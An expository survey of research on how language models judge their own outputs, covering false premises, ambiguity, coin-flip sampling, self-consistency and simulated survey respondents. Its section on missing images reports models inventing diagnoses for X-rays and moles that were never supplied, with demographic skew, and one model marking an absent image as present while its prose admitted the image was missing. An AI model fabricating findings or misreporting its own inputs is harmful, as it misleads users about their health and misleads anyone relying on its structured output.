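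A model can correctly flag a question as flawed and still misidentify the flaw. In a further test, Wang and Blanco took 100 questions from each collection that GPT-4o, given evidence, had correctly flagged. They told it that each question contained a false assumption and asked it to explain the problem. It identified the false assumption in 86% of the (QA)² questions and 93% of the FalseQA ones, but only 67% of those from CREPE, which are genuine questions from Reddit.

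Not every false assumption needs correcting either. One of the questions is which country won the most gold medals in the Olympics in 2020. The method marks it as flawed because the 2020 Games took place in 2021, but the answer "the United States" would still give most people what they wanted.

The harm in accepting a false premise is easier to see when the question is political. For *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) wrote 1,104 questions in German, each with the false premise that a well-known politician had done something at a rival party's conference. One question was whether the audience had not applauded after Lars Klingbeil, a Social Democrat, gave a speech to the Christian Democrats. Each model answered every question three times, and seven annotators read the replies. GPT-4o rejected the premise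 in 84% of its replies, Llama-3-8B in 16% and Mistral-7B in 2%. Mistral-7B accepted the invented event in 92%.

GPT-4o rejected 94% of false premises about unlikely activities, such as a magic show, but only 74% of those about likely ones, such as a speech. In the Klingbeil case, it said that he hadn't given the speech and added that leading politicians rarely speak at a rival's conference. A model that relies on plausibility will tend to reject true but unusual events too. Sieker and colleagues couldn't have detected this, because every premise in their test was false, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

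### Recognising a problem without acting on it

In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), Su and Cardie compare how models respond to ambiguous questions with whether they classify those questions as ambiguous when asked. They took 1,000 questions that people had typed into a search engine. Annotators had labelled 575 of them ambiguous. For instance, "Who played Annie?" has a different answer for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. Ten models, all from 2025 or earlier, answered each question. Separately, they classified each question as ambiguous or not, using a prompt that described what makes a question ambiguous. The table shows six of the ten models.

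| | Ambiguous questions flagged | Clear questions flagged | Ambiguous questions that led the model to ask for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |

Su and Cardie emphasize the gap between the first and last columns, and conclude that models often know a question is ambiguous but don't show it. They suspect that training rewards confident answers. The middle column suggests that models are much worse at recognizing ambiguity than this conclusion implies. GPT-4o flagged most ambiguous questions, but it also flagged most clear ones. The difference between the two rates, which Li and colleagues also calculated for hidden requirements, is 18 percentage points. The best of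 the ten models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reaches 24, and Qwen2.5-14B reaches 1.5, so its verdicts carried almost no information. Some of the flags on "clear" questions may be fair, since annotators can overlook an ambiguity. But GPT-4o also flagged 65% of the questions that people had rewritten to remove an ambiguity.

In the last column, Su and Cardie counted only explicit requests for clarification, so a reply that named all three Annies would count as a direct answer, although it handles the ambiguity well. The few clarifying questions were also poorly targeted. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification slightly more often about clear questions (5.4%) than about ambiguous ones. The better models do show a gap between judging and acting, but their recognition of ambiguity is modest and they almost never act on it.

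Telling a model to point out false assumptions can make it challenge more of them, but it can also make it object to sound questions. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested this in a pilot with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and 240 questions from CREPE, half of which had false premises. With an ordinary prompt, the model explicitly challenged none of the false premises. When told to point out any false assumption instead of answering, it challenged 74% of them, but it also challenged 57% of the sound questions and invented errors in them. For example, it objected that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, isn't an antibiotic. A second small model, Qwen2.5-7B, challenged 76% of false premises and 78% of sound ones, so its objections didn't help tell them apart. Models told to look for a planted hint can over-report in a similar way.

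Wagner had reason to expect this. When asked outright whether a question's premises were sound, five small models gave scores that barely separated false-premise questions from sound ones. The probability that a random false-premise question looked more suspicious than a random sound one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was between 0.64 and 0.67 for four models and 0.43 for the fifth. Simple classifiers that used the models' internal numbers did better, at 0.69 to 0.78. The internal numbers carried more information about the premise than the replies did, as Ferrara found with altered computations.

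That difference was large enough to be useful. When Wagner used a classifier to choose which questions got the instruction to challenge, Llama contested 42% of false premises and 14% of sound ones. It missed more false premises than when it had the instruction for every question, but raised far fewer false objections. Llama's challenges weren't always correct, however. Even with the instruction for every question, it correctly challenged only 47% of the false premises, according to an automatic comparison with reference corrections.

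These are small models, and Wagner doesn't claim that the pattern holds for large ones. GPT-4o did much better on whole CREPE questions, though in a different test. The sound questions served as a control, as the gift card errand did for the car wash. Without them, the instruction would have looked very successful, because challenges rose from 0% to 74%.

### Diagnoses from images that weren't there

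A question about a picture that the user forgot to attach also has a false premise. In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues removed the images from visual questions in 20 categories. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 described details of the missing image, without any sign of doubt, in more than 60% of cases on average. Models also answered standard test questions surprisingly well without the images, but their accuracy fell when they were told that there was no image and asked to guess, so the premise that an image existed did affect their answers.

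In *Hearsay*, a study from Carnegie Mellon University, Vohra (2026) asked what the invented diagnoses depend on. The prompt falsely stated that one image was attached and asked for a description and final diagnosis of "my" chest X-ray, brain MRI or skin mole. One version said nothing about the patient. Twelve others began with a sentence such as "I am a 65-year-old white man", varying age, sex and race. Vohra ran each version 100 times for each image type on each of three models, 11,700 requests in all, and compared the diagnoses for each described patient with those from the version without a description.

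*CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026), the university's own account, reports that the models invented a diagnosis 18% of the time overall, but their behaviour differed widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always refused. Claude Opus 4.7 refused every time when asked about a mole without a description, but diagnosed melanoma 94 times out of 100 for the 65-year-old white man. GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses for every kind of patient and varied the disease with the patient. For the chest X-ray, it named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, in 77% of replies to 32-year-old Black patients of either sex, and a collapsed lung in 54% of replies to white men of the same age.

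To compare whole sets of replies, Vohra used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is 0 when two sets contain the same mix of answers and 1 when they have no answer in common:

D = H(both) − ½[H(first) + H(second)].

H is the entropy of a set of answers, which measures in bits how varied they are, and "both" is the two sets pooled in equal parts. For Claude and the mole, the first set is all refusals, so H is 0. The second is 94% melanoma and 6% refusals, which gives 0.327. The pooled set is 47% melanoma and 53% refusals, which gives 0.997. D is therefore 0.997 − ½(0 + 0.327), or about 0.834. When Vohra only paraphrased the prompt for the same patient, D never rose above 0.079. The patient's description mattered about ten times as much as incidental wording, so the shift in output was not just what any change to the prompt would produce.

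However, when "skin lesion" replaced "skin mole", Claude refused all 100 times, even for the 65-year-old white man. Claude gave a diagnosis only when the prompt included both that description and the word "mole". The same swap, tested on a different patient, barely changed GPT-5.4's responses.

Claude also described the basis for some of its answers. In one reply, it gave the diagnosis as sarcoidosis, "suspected, based on demographics and classic pattern". The comparison supports the claim about demographics, because Claude refused the chest X-ray request when the prompt didn't describe the patient. If "classic pattern" refers to the X-ray, Claude invented that part, since it had no X-ray. As in Lindsey's "bread" experiment, the model combined a claim that had some basis with one that had none.

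Other statements contradicted each other within a single reply. The models had to fill in a form with a field for whether an image was present, and Claude marked one as present in all 100 replies to the 65-year-old white man. Yet in 62 of the 94 replies with a melanoma diagnosis, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that the image was missing. Software that read only the diagnosis field would record melanoma for those 62 replies, even though a person who read only the prose would count them as refusals.

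The prompt's false statement about an attachment makes this a harsher test than forgetting to upload an image, although Asadi and colleagues found high rates without adding any such instruction. The comparison also can't show whether the model was applying a prejudice or real medical statistics, because melanoma is more common in older white men. Vohra acknowledges this and points out that neither would justify a diagnosis from an image that doesn't exist.

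### Asking for a list of assumptions

"List your assumptions" has an advantage over most of the follow-up questions so far, because it doesn't name a specific assumption. In *Conversational User-AI Intervention*, Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) took real conversations in which a user had become dissatisfied and asked models to rewrite the prompt that had led to the disappointing reply. If the rewrite needed information that the conversation didn't contain, the model had to list what it was assuming about the user. Typical assumptions were that the user wanted a step-by-step guide or had Excel 2016.

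People found these lists sensible. In a check of 100 rewrites, five of the researchers identified assumptions in 74 and rated them "very" plausible in 65% of those. But the assumptions' plausibility had no clear relation to whether the rewritten prompt got a better reply. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that early in a conversation a model should ask the user instead of guessing.

The study supports using the request to find out what a user might need to specify. It provides no evidence about why the original reply went wrong, because the lists describe the rewritten prompt's assumptions. The lists may not explain the rewrite either. The instructions tell the model to write the new prompt before listing its assumptions, so the written list can't have guided the wording.

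A list of assumptions can still help the person reading it. *Assumption Harvesting* (Cheng, 2026) describes a workshop that taught eight students and young professionals in Taipei to ask what must be true for a recommendation to make sense. In interviews beforehand, none described checking answers for hidden assumptions. When shown a model's list, they could often pick out the entries that mattered, such as a budget or an intended audience. The group was tiny and the evidence mostly self-reported, but the task suits what models can do, because a user can correct a wrong entry about the budget whether or not it affected the first answer.

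The assumptions an answer needs to make sense can be very different from the factors that produced it. Suppose someone asked Claude Opus 4.7 what its melanoma diagnosis took for granted. A good list would include that there was an image, that it showed the user's own mole, and that the mole looked suspicious, because the diagnosis makes no sense without these. The diagnosis doesn't require the user to be a 65-year-old white man, since other people get melanoma too, yet Claude never gave it when the prompt left out the sentence saying he was one. And no sensible list would include that the user had written "mole" instead of "lesion". Vohra found that influence only by changing the word and running the prompt another 100 times.

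## Coin flips and rhymes: asking whether a sample fits its description

Some prompts ask for a sample, such as a poem in a given form, an example of a concept or the result of a coin flip. A sample should fit the description in the prompt, whereas a melanoma diagnosis should be true. A user can ask the model in a follow-up question whether its sample fits. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with GPT-4o. The model correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth, but produced words that don't rhyme when it had to write in that scheme. When it judged the result, it recognised that the words don't rhyme.

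An experimenter gives a description, the model produces a sample, and the model then judges in a separate query whether the sample fits. In the same conversation, the model could see its earlier claim that a poem rhymes and repeat it. A separate query prevents this, but it also rules out privileged access, because the model receives only the finished text and none of the internal numbers that produced it. The verdict can show whether the model applies the same standard when it writes as when it judges, but it can't be a report on how the model wrote the poem.

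### Asking for wrong answers as well as right ones

Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) named this kind of agreement "generator-validator consistency" in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*. The generator is the model when it produces an answer, and the validator is the same model when it checks one. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15.

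Li, Shrivastava and colleagues measured generator-validator consistency with two designs, because a model that approved everything would score 100% if the measure were simply the share of its own answers it approved. In one design, the model has to produce both right and wrong answers, and it is consistent if it later approves the right ones and rejects the wrong ones. In the other, the model chooses between two texts. For example, after rewriting a sentence to be funnier, it sees the original and the rewrite and has to pick the funnier one. The two appear in random order because a model may be biased towards one position. Guessing gives 50% in both designs.

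GPT-4 averaged 76% consistency. It was consistent on 95% of trivia questions and 94% of rewrites, but on only 62% of puzzles that involved changing one number in an equation to reach a new total. These figures are now out of date, and so is the trouble with 7 + 8. The two designs are still useful, and some later studies are weaker because they don't use them.

### Models judging their own examples

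Mancoridis and colleagues ran a larger self-check on nine models, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. Each model wrote five examples and five non-examples of every concept, then classified each text in separate queries. A mismatch is a text that the model wrote as an example but classified as a non-example, or the reverse.

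The incoherence score is twice the share of mismatches. A model that tossed a coin for each verdict would contradict itself half the time and score 1, while a model that never contradicted itself would score 0. Llama 3.3 scored 0.32 on literary techniques, so 16% of its verdicts didn't match. The table gives scores for six of the nine models.

| | Literary techniques | Game theory | Psychological biases | Overall |
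|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.44 | 1.04 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| o3-mini | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

The paper's text gives the overall range as 0.02 to 0.64, although the lowest score in its table is 0.03. The two best models both write out reasoning before they answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 1.04 on game theory means a mismatch rate of 52%, about what coin flips would give. The model wasn't necessarily guessing, because a model that called every text an example would also score 1.

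A low score doesn't show that the model's standard is correct. In a separate test, seven of the nine models had to construct games to a specification, such as one with a given number of Pareto optimal outcomes. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed on every game theory concept it had defined correctly, yet in the self-check it disagreed with only 8% of its own game theory examples. The specifications made the construction test harder, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but a model can easily make the same mistake when it writes an example and when it judges one.

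By June 2026 the models were newer and the tests more varied. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, ran 12 kinds of generate-and-judge test on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with 491 concepts. Their scale runs the other way:

score = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance).

On this scale, 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Llama's 16% mismatch rate would be 84% agreement, which gives a score of (0.84 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.68, or 1 minus its old score of 0.32.

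On average the models scored 0.89 for valid examples and 0.67 for invalid ones, so their answers were consistent about 94% and 84% of the time. In both tests, however, the consistent reply is "yes", because the second asks whether the text is an *invalid* example. A model inclined to say yes would do well on both, a problem that the 2023 designs avoided. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that separating this tendency from real consistency needs more work. The tendency can't explain every result, since Mistral Large scored −0.44 on invalid examples, answering "no" for 72% of those it had just written.

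Some mismatches are also just noise. Mancoridis and Hitzig repeated 200 of their tests five times each, and on average 92% of the runs matched the most common outcome for that test. A single contradiction may therefore disappear on a second try.

The study also compared models' consistency with how many physician-confirmed medical mistakes they reproduced. More self-consistent models reproduced more of these mistakes, even after the study adjusted for their accuracy on medical exam questions. The link held between models but not between concepts within a single model, and it weakened substantially when the analysis left out one of the 12 tests, so it doesn't show that consistency causes errors. But it is a good reason not to treat a model's approval of its own work as a sign that the work is right.

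### Right answers that a model rarely gives

With open models, researchers can go beyond single verdicts and compare how likely the model is to write an answer with how likely it is to approve that answer when asked. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why these two probabilities shouldn't match, even in a consistent model. Helium and oganesson are both correct when the question asks for a noble gas, so a good judge approves both. But a model can be expected to offer helium more often, because people rarely mention oganesson.

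Their correction compares how likely an answer is when the prompt asks for a right answer with how likely it is when the prompt asks for a wrong one:

score = log p(answer | right answer requested) − log p(answer | wrong answer requested).

Suppose a model answers "oganesson" 0.1% of the time when asked for a noble gas and 0.001% of the time when asked for a gas that isn't noble, and answers "oxygen" 1% and 20% of the time. When the model is asked for a noble gas, the raw probability of oxygen is ten times that of oganesson. The corrected score ranks oganesson first, because the model gives that answer 100 times as often when asked for a noble gas as when asked for one that isn't, and gives oxygen only one-twentieth as often.

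Rodriguez and colleagues derive the correction for an idealised speaker that never gives an answer it believes is wrong when asked for a right one, or the reverse. The derivation leaves an extra term that they can't measure and assume makes little difference. When Gemma-2-9b, a small open model, had to name members of categories, the correction raised the correlation between its writing scores and its approval scores from 0.32 with raw probabilities to 0.48, before any training. So part of the apparent gap between writing and judging came from treating rare answers as though the model had rejected them.

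They then trained models to rank answers the same way in both roles. On programming problems, the correlation reached 0.76 in a larger Gemma model, against 0.49 for the best earlier method. On the category task, an earlier method that used no correction in training did about as well as theirs. They measured how models ranked fixed sets of answers, but didn't test whether the models' own answers improved.

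The noble gas example shows how little a passing verdict may tell a user. Helium fits the description, so a model that answered "helium" every time would pass every check, and the verdicts would never reveal that it left out the other six gases. The same problem arises with descriptions of people, which leave far more unspecified.

### Describing a coin and flipping it

How often each output appears matters most when the description is about frequency. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to produce A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It produced A in all 200 separate calls, though it correctly gave 70% and 30% when asked to describe the distribution.

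The correct description isn't very impressive by itself, because the prompt had already supplied the figures. But when GPT-4o wrote a list of many outcomes in a single call, the proportions also came within five percentage points of the target on all five distributions tested. This is probably because the model can take earlier entries into account as it writes a list, whereas separate calls all start from the same prompt and the model makes the same choice each time.

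Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem. For some targets, the natural log probability of GPT-4o's preferred answer exceeded the runner-up's by more than 14, making the preferred answer over a million times as likely. Temperature divides this gap, and a 70/30 split needs a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Reducing a gap of 14 to that level would take a temperature of about 14/0.85 ≈ 16.5, but OpenAI allows at most 2.

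Smaller models fail in less regular ways. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked Qwen2.5-1.5B to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time. The model could usually state such a coin's bias correctly, but it answered "heads" with probability 67.8%.

### Rejection sampling in words

Statisticians have long had a method for turning samples from one distribution into samples from another. In rejection sampling, an easy source proposes outcomes, and a rule accepts some and discards the rest so that the accepted ones have the right frequencies. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, had language models carry out the accepting and rejecting, and called the method verbalized rejection sampling. It works as follows:

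1. Ordinary computer code flips a fair coin.
2. A prompt describes the target coin and the fair coin in words, and reports the flip.
3. The model reasons about the flip and answers T to accept it or F to reject it.
4. If the model rejects the flip, the code makes a new one, and the process continues until there are enough accepted flips.

Suppose the target is a coin that lands heads 30% of the time. A fair coin produces too many heads, so the rule should keep every tail and only some of the heads. In general, the probability of accepting an outcome x is

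A(x) = P(x) / (M × Q(x)),

where P(x) is its probability under the target and Q(x) its probability under the proposal. M is the largest value of P(x)/Q(x), and dividing by it keeps every acceptance probability at or below 1. Here the ratio is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for heads and 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 for tails, so M is 1.4. The rule accepts heads with a probability of 0.6/1.4 = 3/7 and tails with a probability of 1.4/1.4 = 1.

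Out of 1,400 fair flips, about 700 are heads and 700 are tails. The rule keeps 300 of the heads and all 700 tails, so 30% of the 1,000 flips it keeps are heads.

Xiao and colleagues tested 101 coins, with biases from 0% to 100% heads in steps of one point, and collected 100 flips for each. They then added up the gaps between each coin's target and observed share of heads. When Llama-3.1-70B produced the flips directly, the total was 19.81, an average error of nearly 20 percentage points per coin. With verbalized rejection sampling it was 6.08, or about 6 points per coin. A perfect sampler would total about 3 because of chance variation in 100 flips. The method also reduced the error in the other three models they tested, usually by more than half.

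Simpler remedies were less reliable. Stating the probability of both outcomes instead of one halved Llama's error with direct sampling, but the best wording varied between models. Longer reasoning before the answer didn't consistently help.

The method works partly because the model has to make fewer random choices, though it must still choose at random whether to accept a head. In the example, it can simply accept every tail. If it accepts heads 10 percentage points too often, at 53% instead of 43%, it keeps 370 of the 700, and the final share of heads is 370/1,070, or 34.6%. The same 10-point error in direct sampling would give 40%. For a fair target, the model only has to accept everything, and all the randomness comes from the code.

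The improvement didn't depend on the calculation that the model wrote down. Xiao and colleagues studied a version in which the proposed flip was always the same, so any randomness had to come from the model. Llama's total error was 11.86, still lower than with direct sampling, even though its reasoning often left out M. In the example, that mistake would put the acceptance probability for heads at 60% instead of 43%. When the prompt told the model to include M, its calculations became correct, but the error rose to 18.45.

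### One flip, many flips and rival coins

In verbalized rejection sampling, a model should not accept a flip just because it fits the target coin. Heads and tails are both possible for a coin that lands heads 30% of the time, so a model that accepted every flip that fits would accept all 1,400, and half of them would be heads instead of 30%.

Asking whether a single flip fits a coin's stated bias reveals little, because the answer is almost always yes. A head is consistent with a coin that lands heads 1%, 30% or 99% of the time, and rules out only a coin that never lands heads. A single poem can fail the test, because it either follows an ABAB rhyme scheme or doesn't. Bias is a property of many flips, so each of GPT-4o's 200 answers of "A" would pass on its own, and the problem is visible only in the whole set.

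The training method of Arabi and colleagues depends on this difference. They drew 64 samples for each prompt and gave each one a score of

2 × (q − f),

where q is the target probability of its outcome and f is the share of the other 63 samples with the same outcome. Take the coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, and suppose that 43 of the 64 samples are heads. Each head then scores 2 × (0.005 − 42/63), or about −1.32, so training makes heads less likely. If none of the other samples were heads, a head would score +0.01. The sample is the same in both cases, and only its company has changed. After training on a range of distributions, the model's probability of heads on this coin fell from 67.8% to 4.1%, a great improvement but still eight times too high.

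A questioner who can't retrain the model can still ask it about a whole set of samples. Xiao and colleagues used code to generate sets of 100 flips from 11 coins, with biases from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They showed each set to Llama and asked, for each of the 11 coins, whether the set came from it. Llama was good at rejecting the wrong coins. It sometimes rejected the right one too, which is understandable because a fair coin can give 48 heads instead of 50.

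They then repeated the test with flips that Llama had produced itself. Llama was now much less likely to match a set of flips to the coin it had been told to imitate, except when that coin always or never landed heads. It often chose a coin with a higher share of heads, and the flips did contain too many heads, as anyone can confirm by counting. The follow-up question revealed a bias that no question about a single flip could have found.

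Offering a rival description also strengthens the question. "Does this head fit a 30% coin?" has only one sensible answer, but "Is this head more likely from a 30% coin or a 60% coin?" makes the judge compare. If each coin is equally likely to be the source, the 60% coin is the better guess because it is twice as likely to produce a head. Even a perfect judge would pick the right coin only 65% of the time from one flip, but this rises to 84% from ten flips and 99.9% from 100. A result of 60 heads in 100 flips is more than 200 million times as likely with the 60% coin as with the 30% coin.

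Rival descriptions also help with text, where probabilities are harder to calculate. One task in the 2023 study told a model to write as an advocate for gun control, but to write about the benefits of the Second Amendment. In the paper's example, the resulting text began by calling the right to bear arms critical. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues asked the model whether an advocate for gun control or an advocate for the Second Amendment was more likely to have written it, and the model chose the Second Amendment advocate. If asked only whether a supporter of gun control could have written the text, a model might reasonably say yes, since some supporters would write that. GPT-4's choices on this task matched the persona it had been told to adopt only 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

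The choice has its own weakness because the questioner supplies the alternatives. A judge that has to choose between a 30% coin and a 60% coin will pick one even if the real coin lands heads 95% of the time. Allowing "neither" as an answer helps, and so does offering more alternatives, as Xiao's test did with its 11 coins.

### Which standard produced the sample?

If a model repeatedly rejects its own samples, and the rejections aren't noise, then it writes by one standard and judges by another. But the verdict doesn't identify the standard it wrote by. GPT-4o may have tried to rhyme and failed, or it may have chosen words for their meaning with little regard to sound, and either would result in the same poem and the same verdict. A model may also write a good example and then misjudge it. If asked why it wrote a line that doesn't rhyme, the model would give an explanation, but a reader could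 have invented the same one from the poem.

When Jang and colleagues swapped the probabilities, so that B had 70% and A had 30%, GPT-4o switched from always giving A to always giving B. When another target split the probability equally between the first and last of five options, it always gave the first. The model was clearly reading the instructions, but it answered as if asked to name the most likely outcome, or one of them in a tie, rather than to draw one at random.

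That can't be the full explanation, because some requests have no single most likely outcome. GPT-4o gave 42 in 78% of calls when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100. When it was told not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls. Both numbers would pass any check of whether they fit the description.

The cause of this behavior is harder to establish. Jang and colleagues compared three small models with the base versions they came from, and in each pair the version trained to follow instructions sampled worse. In OLMo-2, whose developers released a version from every stage of training, the average error rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 after successive stages of further training. Jang and colleagues suggest that rewarding single answers is partly responsible, because a model then scores highest by repeating its best answer. But each stage of OLMo-2 builds on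 the one before, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each kind of training contributes on its own.

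## Imagined respondents and imitated authors: what a model adds to a description of a person

The description "a retired farmer" specifies very little about a person, so a model that writes as a retired farmer has to supply the rest. A single text can't show how often the model supplies a particular detail, just as a single flip can't show a coin's bias. Most of the evidence comes from models that stand in for survey respondents or imitate known authors, because their output can be compared with real answers and real sentences.

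### A retired farmer in four steps

The farmer can serve as an illustration. No model wrote the text below, and the counts that follow it are invented. Suppose someone asks for three sentences by a retired farmer about last weekend, and gets this:

> My grandson came up on Saturday and we mended the fence by the creek. My wife baked a pie. On Sunday we went to church, and then I fell asleep in front of the game.

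This shows only that the model can produce such a portrait. The user then asks which details were not in the description. A good reply would list the grandson, the fence, the wife, the pie and the church. Anyone with the transcript could check that list or write it themselves. The list is most likely to omit details that the portrait implies without stating, such as that the farmer is probably a man, probably American and fit enough to mend a fence.

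Models vary a lot in how strictly they judge their own additions. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about a user and set them tasks such as describing the user's apartment. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged that the three facts didn't support between 35% and 49% of each model's claims about the user. It agreed with a human annotator on 95% of a sample of 400 claims. When the models reviewed their own texts, Qwen3-8B flagged 13% of its claims as unsupported, where the judge had flagged 49%. Kimi K2.5 flagged 58% of its own, where the judge had flagged 43%. A low count may therefore mean only that the model is lenient. Self-review was more useful for comparing texts by the same model, because for most models, the texts in which they flagged more claims also tended to have more unsupported claims according to the judge.

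Sun and colleagues also asked the models to list what they could infer from the three facts, and the judge found fault with less than 5% of those inferences. So a user who asks what a model infers about retired farmers may get a cautious list that leaves out the church and the pie. But a model can hardly write three sentences about a farmer's weekend without inventing details, and the same was true of some of the study's tasks, so an added detail isn't necessarily a mistake.

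Next, the user asks whether the text fits the description. The correct answer is yes, but a text by a childless widow who spent the weekend at a jazz festival would fit too. The question can reveal a contradiction, such as a farmer who has to milk the cows before work on Monday, but not a narrow idea of what farmers are like. Model judges can also overlook what a text leaves out. In *PersEvalBench* (2026), two human annotators each caught 94.4% of the cases where a response made too little use of the information given about the user, while the best model judge caught 63.9%.

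Finally, the user changes "farmer" to "accountant" and draws 100 texts for each occupation. Suppose church appears in 60 of the farmers' weekends and 20 of the accountants'. A gap that large would almost never arise by chance, so the change of occupation affected how often the model mentioned church, which none of the earlier steps could establish.

The reason would still be uncertain. The model may have moved the accountant from the countryside to a suburb, and that may have changed the churchgoing. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of simulated attitudes to retirement, warns that details a prompt leaves open can shift when something else in it changes. Stating in both prompts that the person lives in a village would help. But even a well-controlled comparison can't show whether retired farmers really go to church three times as often as retired accountants, which would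 take information about actual farmers and accountants.

### Simulated answers to an election survey

An early test, published in 2024, used that kind of information from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. Political scientists gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo the age, sex, race, education, income, marital status and politics of each of 7,530 people who had answered the survey in 2016 or 2020. ChatGPT then answered as each person 30 times, rating 16 groups, such as Muslims and the Republican Party, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

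Each of ChatGPT's average ratings was within one standard deviation of the human average, and the groups came out in nearly the same order. Being within one standard deviation is a lenient test, though, because people's ratings vary widely. ChatGPT's ratings varied much less. For the gap between partisans' ratings of their own side and the other side, the standard deviation was 31.4 points among people and 16.1 in the simulation. A researcher who used the simulated answers to plan a survey would conclude that 33 partisans were enough to detect a change in that gap since 2012, but based on the human data, the survey would need nearly ten times as many.

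ChatGPT reproduced the relations between variables less well. The political scientists estimated how each personal characteristic was related to each rating, once with the human answers and once with ChatGPT's. The two estimates differed significantly in 48% of cases, and in about a third of those they had opposite signs. ChatGPT also had to write an explanation beside every rating, including the misleading ones.

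The results also depended on the prompt's wording and the date it was run. Leaving politics out of the description greatly increased the errors for politically charged groups. The same prompt produced noticeably milder ratings in July 2023 than in April, after OpenAI updated the model in late June.

Newer models still make people too predictable. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compared three current models with three other US surveys. Opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated in the models' answers as in people's, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation. The worst figures came from GPT-6.1-Sol, the only closed model of the three. It answered all of a person's questions in a single reply, whereas the researchers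 read the open models' answers one question at a time. Having its earlier answers in context may have made GPT-6.1-Sol more consistent, so the comparison doesn't show that stronger models are worse.

A higher temperature or an instruction to be less stereotypical weakens the correlations, but mostly by making each simulated person erratic. When real people answered the same questions ten days apart, they switched sides on 8.1% of them. With these remedies, people simulated by the open model Qwen3.8-27B switched on 15% to 18%. Bang and colleagues had more success when they filled in some of the missing details themselves, giving each simulated person a fixed level of interest in politics, a set of values and, for many, particular issues on which to depart from the party line. At a similar level of consistency, this came closer to the human correlations than any of the alternatives, for both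 open models and all three surveys. Adding hobbies and routines instead didn't work nearly as well on the survey where they tried it, so the improvement apparently came from giving simulated people reasons to disagree with their party, rather than just more biography.

Public survey results may also be in a model's training data, which would make the simulation look better than it is. *Beyond Averages* (2026) avoided this by using an unpublished experiment from 2010 on how Koreans bought instant noodles under 12 promotions. The models reproduced people's preferences among the promotions reasonably well, but not the spread in how many packets people bought.

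### Describing a group and answering as its members

A user could skip the imagined farmer and ask what percentage of retired farmers hold some opinion. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared the two approaches. Models either stated a group's percentages or wrote a row of 30 answers as if from its members. The error is half the sum of the differences between the real and predicted shares:

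D = ½ Σ |p − q|.

If 60% of a group says yes and the model predicts 80%, the shares for "yes" and "no" are both off by 0.2, so D is 0.2. The 2024 version of Claude Opus had an average error of 0.226 when it stated percentages and 0.325 when it wrote out answers. GPT-4's average errors were 0.229 and 0.278. Giving every option an equal share would have given an average error of 0.363.

Part of this gap comes from the design. Thirty answers can't reproduce a set of percentages exactly, so even a perfect sampler would have had an error of about 0.115, which didn't affect the stated percentages. Still, *BehaviorBench* (2026) found the same pattern in most general-purpose models on behavioural science tasks, and Jang and colleagues had found it with coins.

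Further training seems to help with one task and hurt the other. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with versions trained further as assistants, using 59 economic questions from a US survey. The table gives the same error measure, averaged over the general public and six groups.

| | Stating percentages: base | Stating percentages: assistant | Answering as members: base | Answering as members: assistant |
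|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.236 | 0.213 | 0.263 | 0.458 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.278 | 0.285 | 0.248 | 0.372 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.223 | 0.185 | 0.274 | 0.427 |

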